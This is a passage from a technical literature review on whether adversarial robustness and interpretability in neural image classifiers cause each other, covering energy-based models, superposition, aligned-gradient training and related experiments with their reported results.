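and the usual classification loss equals *E*(*x*, *y*) − *E*(*x*).

Adding the same function of the input to every class score shifts both energies equally, so it changes neither the loss nor the answers. But it can change the implied density *p*(*x*) in almost any way. Ordinary training therefore does not specifically push a classifier to model its data well. The same freedom let Srinivas and Fleuret alter a classifier's gradients without affecting its loss.

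Attacks on standard networks show how poor the implied density can be. In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) found that a common attack, which aims only for a wrong answer, greatly lowers *E*(*x*) in a standard CIFAR-10 network, so the altered images are more likely than the real ones under the network's implied density. Robust training brings the energies of real and altered images closer together, and among leading robust classifiers, those with a smaller gap tended to be more robust.

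In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) tracked the class-specific energy *E*(*x*, *y*) during adversarial training. The attack finds a nearby image with high energy, and the next update lowers the energy there. Repeating this makes the energy low and flat around real images. Someone who generates a picture by following the gradient to lower energy then moves towards realistic images instead of away from them.

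If that is right, random noise should also work, but less efficiently, because it raises the energy only by chance. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on images with three levels of added noise. The classifiers were nearly identical in accuracy, but only the one trained with the strongest noise generated clearly recognisable cars, birds and ships. Kaur and colleagues left open whether smoothing works through training on noise or through averaging the gradient afterwards. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, noisy training alone seems to have been enough, although the procedure for generating images also adds fresh noise at each step.

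Zhu and colleagues then trained a classifier to lower this energy directly and to model the images as well as the labels. Its generated CIFAR-10 images had an Inception Score of 8.80, compared with 7.50 for those of an ordinary robust classifier. Learning about the data therefore seems to be only a side effect of adversarial training. Mirza and colleagues likewise found that robust classifiers differ in how well they generate images. Their *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025) adds that such classifiers can combine image quality with variety only to a limited extent.

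### Direct cause or common cause?

Some models become more robust and learn to generate images together, without adversarial training. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier to model the joint distribution of images and labels, which made it more robust and able to generate images. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports that an energy-based model trained without adversarial examples resisted attacks on CIFAR-10. For pixel changes above 13 on the 0-to-255 scale, it outperformed the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

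Learning the data distribution may therefore cause both robustness and recognisable gradients. The evidence has two weaknesses, though. The energy-based model was only 49.6% accurate on unchanged images. It also adjusted each attacked image before classifying it, to make the image more likely under each class, and this could undo part of the attack.

In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025), Yin, Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches, using adversarial training both to make a classifier robust and to train it as a generative model. In slides for the work, *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026), they argue as motivation that a classifier's decisions become "grounded and explainable" when they draw on a good model of the data. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on the account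 of Srinivas and colleagues to justify using robust networks to find realistic changes that would alter a classifier's answer.

Srinivas and colleagues varied the training objective themselves, so their results show that robust training changes the gradients, not only that robustness and recognisable gradients are correlated. It is less clear that training changes the gradients by making the network robust. For small changes to the input, off-manifold robustness and gradient alignment are the same property, so neither can cause the other, and the training objective produces both. Overall robustness is a less plausible cause, because it keeps rising in the excessive regime while the gradients lose their resemblance to the data. Changing the gradients may also affect robustness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that training gradients to match image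 edges makes ImageNet classifiers more robust.

A network can also acquire on-manifold gradients without learning which images are likely. In the two-coordinate example, the penalised model's gradient lies exactly along the data. But if its output is read as a negative energy, the implied density grows without limit as the first coordinate increases, so the most extreme inputs would be the most likely. For that model, the penalty alone explains the aligned gradient. Generating a convincing image of a class also requires the gradient to point towards the part of the manifold where the real examples lie.

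## Does robustness reduce the overlap of features inside a network?

The superposition explanation is about how a network stores the features it detects. If robust training makes feature directions overlap less, the features would interfere less with one another. Each feature should then be easier to read, and neurons might come closer to having one meaning each.

Suppose the direction of one feature, "dog", overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. If one of the others has strength 0.05, the reading for "dog" rises by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The network can filter out an error that small by subtracting a constant and then applying a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. But if an adversary raises all 50 by 0.05, the reading rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25, although nothing about dogs has changed. If "dog" were orthogonal (at right angles) to the others, its reading would not change.

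The size of the adversary's advantage depends on the perturbation set. If each feature can change by at most 0.05, the adversary can add 0.05 to the reading directly and 0.25 through the other features, so overlap makes the attack six times as strong. If the limit is instead a Euclidean length ε for the whole change, the reading of feature *j* can move by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\sum_{i\ne j}(\mathbf v_j^{\top}\mathbf v_i)^2},$$

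which is 1.22ε in this example, compared with ε when there is no overlap. For *k* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, the quantity under the root averages at least *k*/*m*, because the matrix of overlaps has at most *m* non-zero eigenvalues and they add up to *k*. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the average is at least 5.

Overlap can therefore be nearly harmless on ordinary inputs and still make a network easy to attack. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) also distinguishes reliability from robustness, because guarantees for networks that compute in superposition usually assume that nobody chose the active features based on the network's directions.

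### Controlling overlap in small networks

Elhage and colleagues proposed the connection in 2022 and tested it on very small networks. The input *x* is a list of feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector **h** and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$\mathbf h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf h+b).$$

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, so the matrix *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*W* contains the overlap between every pair of features. Without superposition, its first row is (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε now stands for a small overlap. When features are sparser (more often zero), they interfere less often and the network stores more of them. Researchers can therefore control superposition by changing how sparse the features are in the data.

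Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLU outputs were zero about 99% of the time, which left no gradient to follow. So the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*W* and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

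They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only with attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. They noted that superposition could explain why robust models are more interpretable, but hesitated to say how much it contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis extended both experiments in 2025, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. In the first, they trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity and attacked each with one gradient step, after adding a little noise to avoid zero gradients. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs being attacked, which could confound the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should instead make networks with more superposition less vulnerable, because when fewer features are active, an attack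 has fewer open paths through the ReLUs.

In the second experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these robust networks stored fewer features per dimension than standard ones. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. Because the sparsity was the same, this experiment gives clearer evidence than the first that robust training reduces overlap, at least in these networks.

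Gorton and Lewis's printed formula for features per dimension divides the sum of squared weights by the number of features, 100, whereas Elhage and colleagues divide by the number of dimensions, here 20. If a network stored all 100 features at full length, the printed formula would give 1 and the original 5. Gorton and Lewis treat any value above 1 as superposition, so the printed formula is probably a misprint. The error would not affect comparisons between their networks, because the divisor is the same for all.

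The amount of superposition only partly determines vulnerability. Robust networks resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict. Vulnerability also dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. This is probably because raising one feature in a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, which the ReLU then sets to zero. An adversary can therefore use a feature to suppress its active partner, but not to activate an inactive one.

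### Compressing a classifier on purpose

Stevinson and colleagues controlled compression by changing the network as well as the data. In their artificial task, each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of *k* classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network must pass this information through *m* dimensions. They can recompute the correct answer after any change, so they count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct one does not.

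Their theory predicts the best attack exactly. If **w**<sub>j</sub> and **w**<sub>k</sub> are the directions along which the network reads the current and target classes, and *W*<sub>e</sub> is the matrix that compresses the input, the best Euclidean perturbation is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(\mathbf w_k-\mathbf w_j).$$

In networks with three classes per dimension, the perturbations that projected gradient descent found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means an identical direction. When the researchers forced one class to stay orthogonal to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attempts at each attack size succeeded.

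The next table gives the share of inputs that networks with two or five dimensions still classified correctly after an attack of length 0.2.

| Network | One class per dimension | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Both compression and the number of classes increase along a row, and more classes make the task harder. The added classes cannot explain the whole effect, because the network kept 87.2% accuracy with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

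Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much it changed the score of every class other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They measured accuracy under attack using pixel changes of up to 2/255.

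| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation between actual and predicted pushes | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In the narrowest networks, overlap predicts the form of the attack very well. But accuracy under attack hardly changed when the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Of the images they had classified correctly before the attack, the narrowest networks still classified about 20% correctly under attack and the widest 15%, so the networks with less overlap were, if anything, slightly less robust.

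Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability does not come from a general lack of capacity. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell along with ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under attack was low at every width. The figures also count against the idea that overlap among the class directions makes these image classifiers vulnerable. Overlap in earlier layers might still be responsible, since the researchers narrowed only one layer. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and an adversary could exploit a different weakness.

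### Reconstruction error as a stand-in for overlap

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features, so their overlaps can't be calculated directly. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet, with Euclidean perturbation limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries at a time, and at each setting they reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error.

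(Gorton and Lewis list the last stage as having 2,048 dimensions, but ResNet-18 has only 512 there. The figure matches ResNet-50, so either the description or the model's name seems to be wrong.)

They infer that the robust networks have less superposition, and write that they have no other hypothesis for why the error falls. But the error could also fall because fewer features are active at once. Suppose a standard network has 40 equally strong orthogonal features active on each image and a robust network has 20. An autoencoder with 16 entries would miss 60% of the standard network's signal (24 of 40 features) and 20% of the robust network's (4 of 20), even though neither network's features overlap. Robust ImageNet networks are less accurate than standard ones, so they may also detect fewer things in each image.

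Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary entries were active before and after an attack. In the last stage, a multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Attacks that exploit interference should activate many features, so the larger increase fits their account. But the autoencoder might need more entries for any activations unlike those it was trained on.

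Sparse autoencoders in general also call for caution, because a good score on common tests does not establish that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment with autoencoders whose dictionary directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

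### Robust networks with more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition, and found that it does not. They too start from a sparse autoencoder, but they measure how evenly the network spreads its activity over the dictionary. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is entry *i*'s share of all activation across the data, the number of effective features is

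$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four entries with equal shares give *F* = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of neurons. In small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, where the true overlaps are known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

The researchers adversarially trained fully connected and convolutional networks of different widths on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of small clothing images, and varied the number of classes. The number of effective features as much as doubled on two-class tasks but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

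Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features (the abundance regime), while one with little spare capacity has to drop some (the scarcity regime).

The pattern has exceptions. In some three-class experiments, mild adversarial training increased the number of features, but stronger training reduced it below the starting value. Fully connected networks sometimes had fewer features on two-class tasks than on three-class ones. The researchers cannot explain these cases.

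In Bereska and colleagues' ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, the effect of adversarial training varied by layer. It reduced the number of effective features by up to half in the first layers, hardly changed it in the middle layers, and raised it by up to four times in the last two groups of layers. When they cut the network's width to a quarter, the increase in the late layers disappeared and the decrease in the early layers weakened. They suggest, but did not test, that early layers respond to simple image statistics that an attacker can easily exploit, while later layers carry meaningful information and can safely add to it.

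Gorton and Lewis found lower reconstruction error in robust ResNet-18 networks, which seems to conflict with the increase in the late layers. The difference in tasks may explain part of the conflict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so Bereska and colleagues' account implies that the ImageNet networks are more likely to be in the scarcity regime.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that before robust training a layer uses 20 features, all equally active on every image, and afterwards it uses 100, of which each image activates only five. The number of effective features rises from 20 to 100, which is a fivefold increase in superposition by that measure. Superposition falls sharply by the other measure, because the error of an autoencoder limited to eight entries drops from 60% to nearly zero. The autoencoder previously missed 12 of the 20 active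 features and can now include all five. If the layer has at least 100 dimensions, every feature can have its own orthogonal direction both before and after training, so the features may not overlap in either case.

Bereska and colleagues' results therefore contradict the prediction that robust networks always use fewer features. But they do not show that overlap increases, because the number of effective features could quadruple and still be smaller than the number of neurons. Similarly, the lower reconstruction error that Gorton and Lewis found on ImageNet does not show that overlap decreases. Evidence that robust training reduces overlap comes mainly from the small artificial networks.

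### Which features does robust training drop?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi asks why adversarial training would reduce overlap in those small networks. The networks again have 100 features in 20 dimensions, and Elimadi counts a feature as dropped if its column in *W* has a length below 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones at all four sparsity levels in the study, but Elimadi chose those levels because the difference appeared there consistently. At lower sparsity both kinds of network dropped most features, and at higher sparsity both kept them all.

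Elimadi tested which features a network drops by building data with 30 "robust" features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 "non-robust" ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. The standard network kept all 100 at the two highest levels, so adversarial training must have caused the loss there.

Elimadi takes this as evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping non-robust features. But in this experiment a feature counts as non-robust only because its values are small. The attack's size is a tenth of the average input's length, and strong features account for nearly all of that length. The published procedure for generating the data implies an attack size of roughly 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the sparsity. An active strong feature is always above 4.6, but a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so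 the attack can easily erase or fake it.

Losing a weak feature also adds little to the squared error, at most 0.2² = 0.04, compared with up to 6² = 36 for a strong one. So it is not surprising that the network loses the weak features first.

The result does not show whether the surviving features are more meaningful. The weak features could stand for the outline of a cat's ears and the strong ones for a blotch in the corner, and the network would still drop the ears. Whether a feature survives depends on its size relative to the perturbation set, as with the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task. The network also only reconstructs its input, without labels, so its features cannot be useful or non-robust in the sense Ilyas and colleagues defined. Elimadi acknowledges that the experiment only approximates their division of features.

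Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the ones the network kept. The paper gives the overlap matrix as *WW*<sup>⊤</sup>, but *W* has 20 rows and 100 columns, so this is a 20-by-20 matrix that compares hidden units. Comparing features requires the 100-by-100 matrix *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*W*. Elimadi averages the results over kept and dropped features, which makes sense only with the larger matrix, so the error may be in the printed formula rather than in the calculation.

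Even with the correct matrix, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because Elimadi normalises *W* before measuring overlap. A dropped feature's column is almost zero, so normalising it scales its tiny weights up to full length, in a direction the network hardly uses. The more informative finding is that each kept feature's overlaps add up to about −1, as they would in antipodal pairs.

### Cleaner neurons without dropping features

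*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) describes another way for adversarial training to reduce unwanted responses. In this account, adversarial training removes a small contaminated part of each feature that ordinary training has already learned, rather than learning new robust features or removing the non-robust ones.

They use "feature" to mean the weights of a hidden neuron. They assume that each input is a sparse combination of hidden patterns, and in their main analysis the patterns are orthogonal and there are no more patterns than input dimensions. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network gives each neuron a "dense mixture", a small response to many patterns besides its main one. This mixture builds up because each training step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and all the patterns contribute to that average.

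The mixture matters only under attack. Suppose, for example, that a neuron has a weight of 1 on its main pattern and 0.01 on each of 10,000 others. In an ordinary input, perhaps 25 of the others are active, each with a strength of 0.2 and a random sign. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving about 0.01 × 0.2 × √25 = 0.01. If an adversary instead shifts all 10,000 by 0.003 in the harmful direction, the neuron's input changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.003 = 0.3, even though the whole shift has a Euclidean length of only 0.3.

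This mixture resembles interference, but it doesn't come from packing too many features into too few dimensions. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute it to gradient descent, and point out that correlations between patterns cannot cause it when the patterns are orthogonal. In their setting, ordinary training leaves the network easy to fool even with unlimited data, while adversarial training removes enough of the mixture to make the network robust. A robust network could therefore have cleaner neurons without having less superposition.

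Allen-Zhu and Li checked the idea on AlexNet and ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10. For most neurons, the weights before and after adversarial training had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more, while both were very different from the random starting weights. In ResNet-34, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to more than 42%. So a modest change to each neuron's weights can accompany a large gain in robustness. But they started adversarial training from the trained standard network, which made the weights more likely to stay similar. Training a robust network from scratch would be a harder test.

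Allen-Zhu and Li report that features remain, while Elimadi reports that they disappear. Differences in their artificial data may explain this. Elimadi made 70 features far weaker than the other 30, so the weak ones were obvious candidates to drop. Allen-Zhu and Li gave all their patterns similar importance, so dropping any of them would have hurt performance.

### Would less overlap make features clearer to people?

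None of these artificial experiments tests the last step of the superposition explanation, which is that separating features helps people understand the network. The experiments can measure how accurately a network separates its features, but those features are random numbers with no human meaning, so there is nothing for a person to recognise or name.

Reducing overlap also doesn't necessarily give each neuron a single meaning. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to several features even when all the features are orthogonal. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, "dog" and "car". The features are at right angles to each other, so they don't overlap, but each is at 45° to both neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both dogs and cars.

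Bereska and colleagues found something similar with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons respond to more features, because the network has to spread each feature over several neurons in case one is switched off. So a network can apparently have less superposition even though its neurons are harder to interpret.

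Overlap doesn't always prevent interpretation. If a sparse autoencoder separates overlapping features, a person can examine each one without any change to the network. Less overlap might still make that separation more accurate, and Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment, covered in the section on language and audio models, partly tests this. A more direct test would change the overlap in a real network without robust training. Gorton and Lewis knew of no way to do that, though researchers have trained networks to have neurons that each have a single meaning, as the next section describes.

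Elimadi lists as an open question whether less superposition would make real robust models more interpretable. Bereska and colleagues say robust training might replace meaningless shortcuts with a larger number of features that people recognise, or it might improve interpretability only when networks have to drop features. They add that deciding between these would require measuring interpretability as well as counting features.

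## Does making a model more interpretable make it robust?

Most of the studies so far made networks robust and then examined their gradients, features or neurons. The reverse experiment is to train a network to make one of these interpretable, then attack it to see whether it is robust. The test is fair only if the training doesn't also make the network robust in some other way, which is hard to ensure.

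### Training gradients to point at something

The most direct attempt comes from Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* They add a term to the usual classification loss that rewards each class score's gradient for pointing in a chosen direction. If *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the score for class *k* and *g*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the chosen direction, the network minimises

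$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_k\left(1-\frac{\nabla f_k(x)^{\top}g_k(x)}{\lVert\nabla f_k(x)\rVert\,\lVert g_k(x)\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the penalty is zero when they match. The network never trains on adversarial examples.

Nobody knows the ideal directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. Three of them point from the current image *x* towards a picture *r*<sub>k</sub> of the class, so that *g*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = *r*<sub>k</sub> − *x*. The picture is one arbitrary training image, the average of all the class's training images, or the nearest image in a small sample from the class. A fourth substitute comes from a diffusion model. If *x*<sub>t</sub> is a noisy version of *x*, the target is

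$$g_k(x)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid k)-\nabla\log p(x_t),$$

which by Bayes' rule equals ∇ log *p*(*k* | *x*<sub>t</sub>). Ganz and colleagues also considered copying the gradients of an adversarially trained network, but they do not count this as evidence, because the copy could inherit the original's robustness.

They first checked by eye that changing an image to raise a class's score added visible features of that class. Then they ran AutoAttack. Each cell below gives accuracy on unchanged images, followed by accuracy under attacks of Euclidean length 0.5. A dash means they report no figure.

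| Dataset and network | Standard | Class-average targets | Diffusion targets | Adversarial training (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.6% / 0.0% | 81.4% / 47.3% | 78.6% / 55.4% | 86.8% / 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 80.5% / 0.9% | 79.0% / 13.7% | 85.8% / 61.0% | 72.8% / 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.3% / 0.2% | – | 81.9% / 42.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, MLP-Mixer (no convolutions or attention) | 72.1% / 0.5% | – | 63.0% / 36.0% | – |
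| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.4% / 0.0% | 58.9% / 19.9% | 55.9% / 29.3% | 58.1% / 30.5% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | 82.6% / 0.0% | 70.7% / 58.9% | 74.8% / 66.0% | 55.0% / 46.0% |

These are large gains under a demanding attack. Training with the diffusion targets beat adversarial training on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, and on the vision transformer, which is hard to train adversarially from scratch. It did less well against pixel changes of up to 8/255, where the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 kept 24.0% accuracy, compared with 37.6% for one trained against such changes. Raising λ made the altered images more recognisable and the network more robust.

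### Does the objective shrink the gradient anyway?

Penalizing large input gradients already makes networks more robust, so Ganz and colleagues chose a loss based on the cosine between the gradient and a target, which does not depend on the gradient's size.

Correcting the gradient's direction can still shrink the gradient indirectly. In the two-coordinate example used for the manifold explanation, the model has weights (1, 0.9) and the data vary only in the first coordinate. Aligning the gradient with the data removes the second weight, which reduces the gradient's length from 1.35 to 1 without any loss of fit. If the model classifies by the sign of its output, the distance from the input (1, 0) to the decision boundary rises from 0.74 to 1. If the second weight had started at 10, the distance would have risen from 0.1 to 1.

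An artificial experiment by Ganz and colleagues looks similar. They placed two classes along a line in the plane, and a standard network's decision boundary ran very close to that line. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 0.0% under attack. A network trained with nearest-image targets had a wider margin and was still 75.5% accurate under attack.

So the objective may work by removing sensitivity that the network doesn't need, much as a gradient penalty does. Measuring how much of the gain in robustness comes from this would require comparing the size of the gradients with the top class's lead over the runner-up, before and after training, but Ganz and colleagues report no gradient sizes.

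### Do the targets bring robustness with them?

Suppose the gradient of *f*<sub>k</sub> pointed exactly towards a fixed picture *r*<sub>k</sub> from every possible image. The score would then depend only on the image's Euclidean distance from *r*<sub>k</sub>. If this function of distance were the same for every class, the network would choose the class with the nearest picture. A change of length ε could then alter the answer only if the distances to the two nearest pictures differed by at most 2ε.

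This argument also holds if each *r*<sub>k</sub> is a patch of television static. Real training only approximates the target directions, and only at the training images, but the targets still push the network towards Euclidean robustness, whatever they depict. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, one arbitrary photograph per class worked almost as well as the class average (46.6% against 47.3%), which hints that the exact content of the targets matters little.

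The diffusion targets have a related problem, because they approximate the gradients of an ideal classifier for noisy images, and training on noisy images can itself make a classifier robust. The diffusion model isn't trained on adversarial examples, so this is a milder form of the circularity that Ganz and colleagues wanted to avoid. The targets also contain extra information about the data, which may be why the vision transformer became more accurate on unchanged images too.

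A control with meaningless targets, such as a fixed random pattern for each class, would show whether recognisability contributes to robustness. Ganz and colleagues report no such control. Their vision transformer results suggest that the appearance of a model's gradients is a poor indicator of its robustness. With the simpler targets, the transformer's gradients looked better aligned than a standard network's, but its accuracy under attack was only 13.7 to 15.5%.

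### Stable explanations

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained networks whose explanations stay the same when the input changes slightly. Their explanation is a class activation map, which divides a class's score among the regions of the image so that the parts add up to the score. Let *I*<sub>y</sub>(*x*) be the map for the correct class *y*, and let *x*′ be an altered image that the network assigns to another class *y*′. Boopathy and colleagues prove that

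$$\tfrac12\lVert I_y(x)-I_y(x')\rVert_1+\tfrac12\lVert I_{y'}(x)-I_{y'}(x')\rVert_1\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

The inequality holds because a successful attack has to close the gap between the two scores, and a map must change by at least as much as its total does. If the scores start at 6 and 2, the gap is 4 and the left-hand side must reach at least 2. If it stays below 2 for every permitted change to the input, no attack towards *y*′ can succeed.

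During training, the researchers search for the permitted change to an image that most alters the maps, and penalise that alteration. They then attacked 200 test images with 200 steps of projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, their network kept 27.0% accuracy, compared with 17.0% for an adversarially trained network and 6.0% for a standard one. Stabilising only the correct class's map gave 6.5%, as the theory would suggest. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in training, the adversarially trained network did better, with 89.0% accuracy against 79.0% for the network with stable maps. At 0.4, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 0.0%, while the network with stable maps kept 14.0%.

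The CIFAR-10 baseline looks weak compared with Ganz and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, which kept 37.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of the same size. However, the two studies differ in training and in the images tested.

This is also not a clean test of whether interpretability makes a model robust. A stable map need not mean anything to a person, since a map that never changes is perfectly stable. And because the parts of a map add up to the class score, keeping the map steady under the worst permitted change to the input also keeps the score steady. The method is therefore close to adversarial training with a more detailed target. Boopathy and colleagues did find recognisable textures when they visualised their networks' features, but that is the familiar link from robustness to recognisability.

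### Grouping images by class

In *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020) set out to test the path from "semantics to robustness". Their method, ClusTR, trains a network normally, then moves each image's representation towards cluster centres for its own class and away from those of other classes. At test time, it classifies an image by the nearest centres.

Take two classes with one centre each, **μ**₁ and **μ**₂, and suppose the representation φ(*x*) never changes by more than *K* times the change in the input. An image in class 1 keeps its label under any change shorter than

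$$\frac{\lVert\varphi(x)-\boldsymbol\mu_2\rVert^2-\lVert\varphi(x)-\boldsymbol\mu_1\rVert^2}{2K\,\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_2-\boldsymbol\mu_1\rVert}.$$

The clustering loss is meant to increase the numerator, the distance between the class centres. But multiplying the whole representation by ten multiplies both this distance and *K* by ten, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Clustering therefore helps only if the classes move apart faster than the network's sensitivity, *K*, grows, and the loss does not limit *K*.

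Alfarra and colleagues report that ClusTR outperformed adversarially trained networks by 3% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) when attacked by projected gradient descent with pixel changes of up to 8/255. This attack relies on gradients, which can become too small to follow when well-separated clusters lead a classifier to assign nearly all its probability to one class. The result is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a similar result under AutoAttack would be.

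"Semantic" here also means little more than "grouped by label". A network could cluster all the dog images together using a faint pattern that no person would notice.

### Neurons with one meaning

The superposition explanation also suggests the reverse experiment of separating a real network's features without robust training and then attacking the network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, carried out the first half. They started with a ResNet-18 trained on unlabelled images by contrastive learning, and used two methods to obtain features that each had a clearer single meaning. One was to repeat the training with negative activations set to zero, which makes most neurons respond almost exclusively to images of one class. The other was to pass the original network's output through a sparse autoencoder.

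They then trained a linear classifier on each set of features, using increasingly unreliable labels. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet with correct labels, accuracy was nearly the same, at 66.8% for the original features, 66.7% for the non-negative ones and 66.2% for the autoencoder's. With 90% of the training labels wrong, accuracy fell to 34.4% for the original features, but only to 48.1% for the non-negative ones and 45.9% for the autoencoder's.

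Zhang and colleagues also found gains under random input noise, under natural shifts in the data, and when they tested for overfitting by further training a network on only a tenth of the labelled images. Their list of robustness tests does not include adversarial attacks.

The omission matters because overlap between features mainly helps an adversary. Wrong labels are a different problem, since they affect what the classifier learns rather than how it responds to an altered input. The autoencoder version leaves the underlying network unchanged, so an adversary can still exploit its weaknesses. Sparse features may also simply be harder to overfit, whether or not people can interpret them.

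### What success in both directions would establish

Adversarial training gives a network more recognisable gradients, and Ganz and colleagues' training for recognisable gradients makes a network more robust. Each property might cause the other, but the results could also come from a shared cause, because nobody can adjust a network's interpretability directly. Researchers change the training objective, which changes the weights, and both properties depend on the weights.

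If both objectives reduce the network's sensitivity to changes that do not occur in real images, as the manifold explanation proposes, both experiments would succeed even if neither property affected the other. In the two-coordinate example, removing the second weight changes both the gradient's direction and the distance to the boundary, but neither change causes the other. A shared cause would also explain why both properties rise steadily with λ, since a larger λ would act on that cause more strongly.

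Success in both directions is evidence against the view that robustness affects the gradients but not the reverse, unless training a model to have such gradients also creates robustness in some other way. The targets in Ganz and colleagues' experiment may well do so. Cases that change one property while leaving the other alone would be more informative.

### Readable templates, fragile answers

In *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, Satkiewicz (2024) claims to have a counterexample showing that recognisable gradients do not imply robustness. His network distinguishes handwritten threes from fives with about 5,000 parameters. Its central layer compares the image with eight learned templates, each in 32 slightly shifted, rotated or distorted versions. The templates look like parts of digits. The complete network is about 99.5% accurate on unchanged images and 92% accurate when AutoAttack can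 change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most of that robustness comes from a layer placed in front of the templates. It sorts pixel values roughly into "off" (below 0.365), "on" (above 0.556) and undecided, so a black pixel raised to 0.3 still counts as off, and a white one lowered to 0.7 still counts as on. Adding this layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 86%. Satkiewicz used no adversarial training, but he trained on images with random noise, which added about 62 percentage points.

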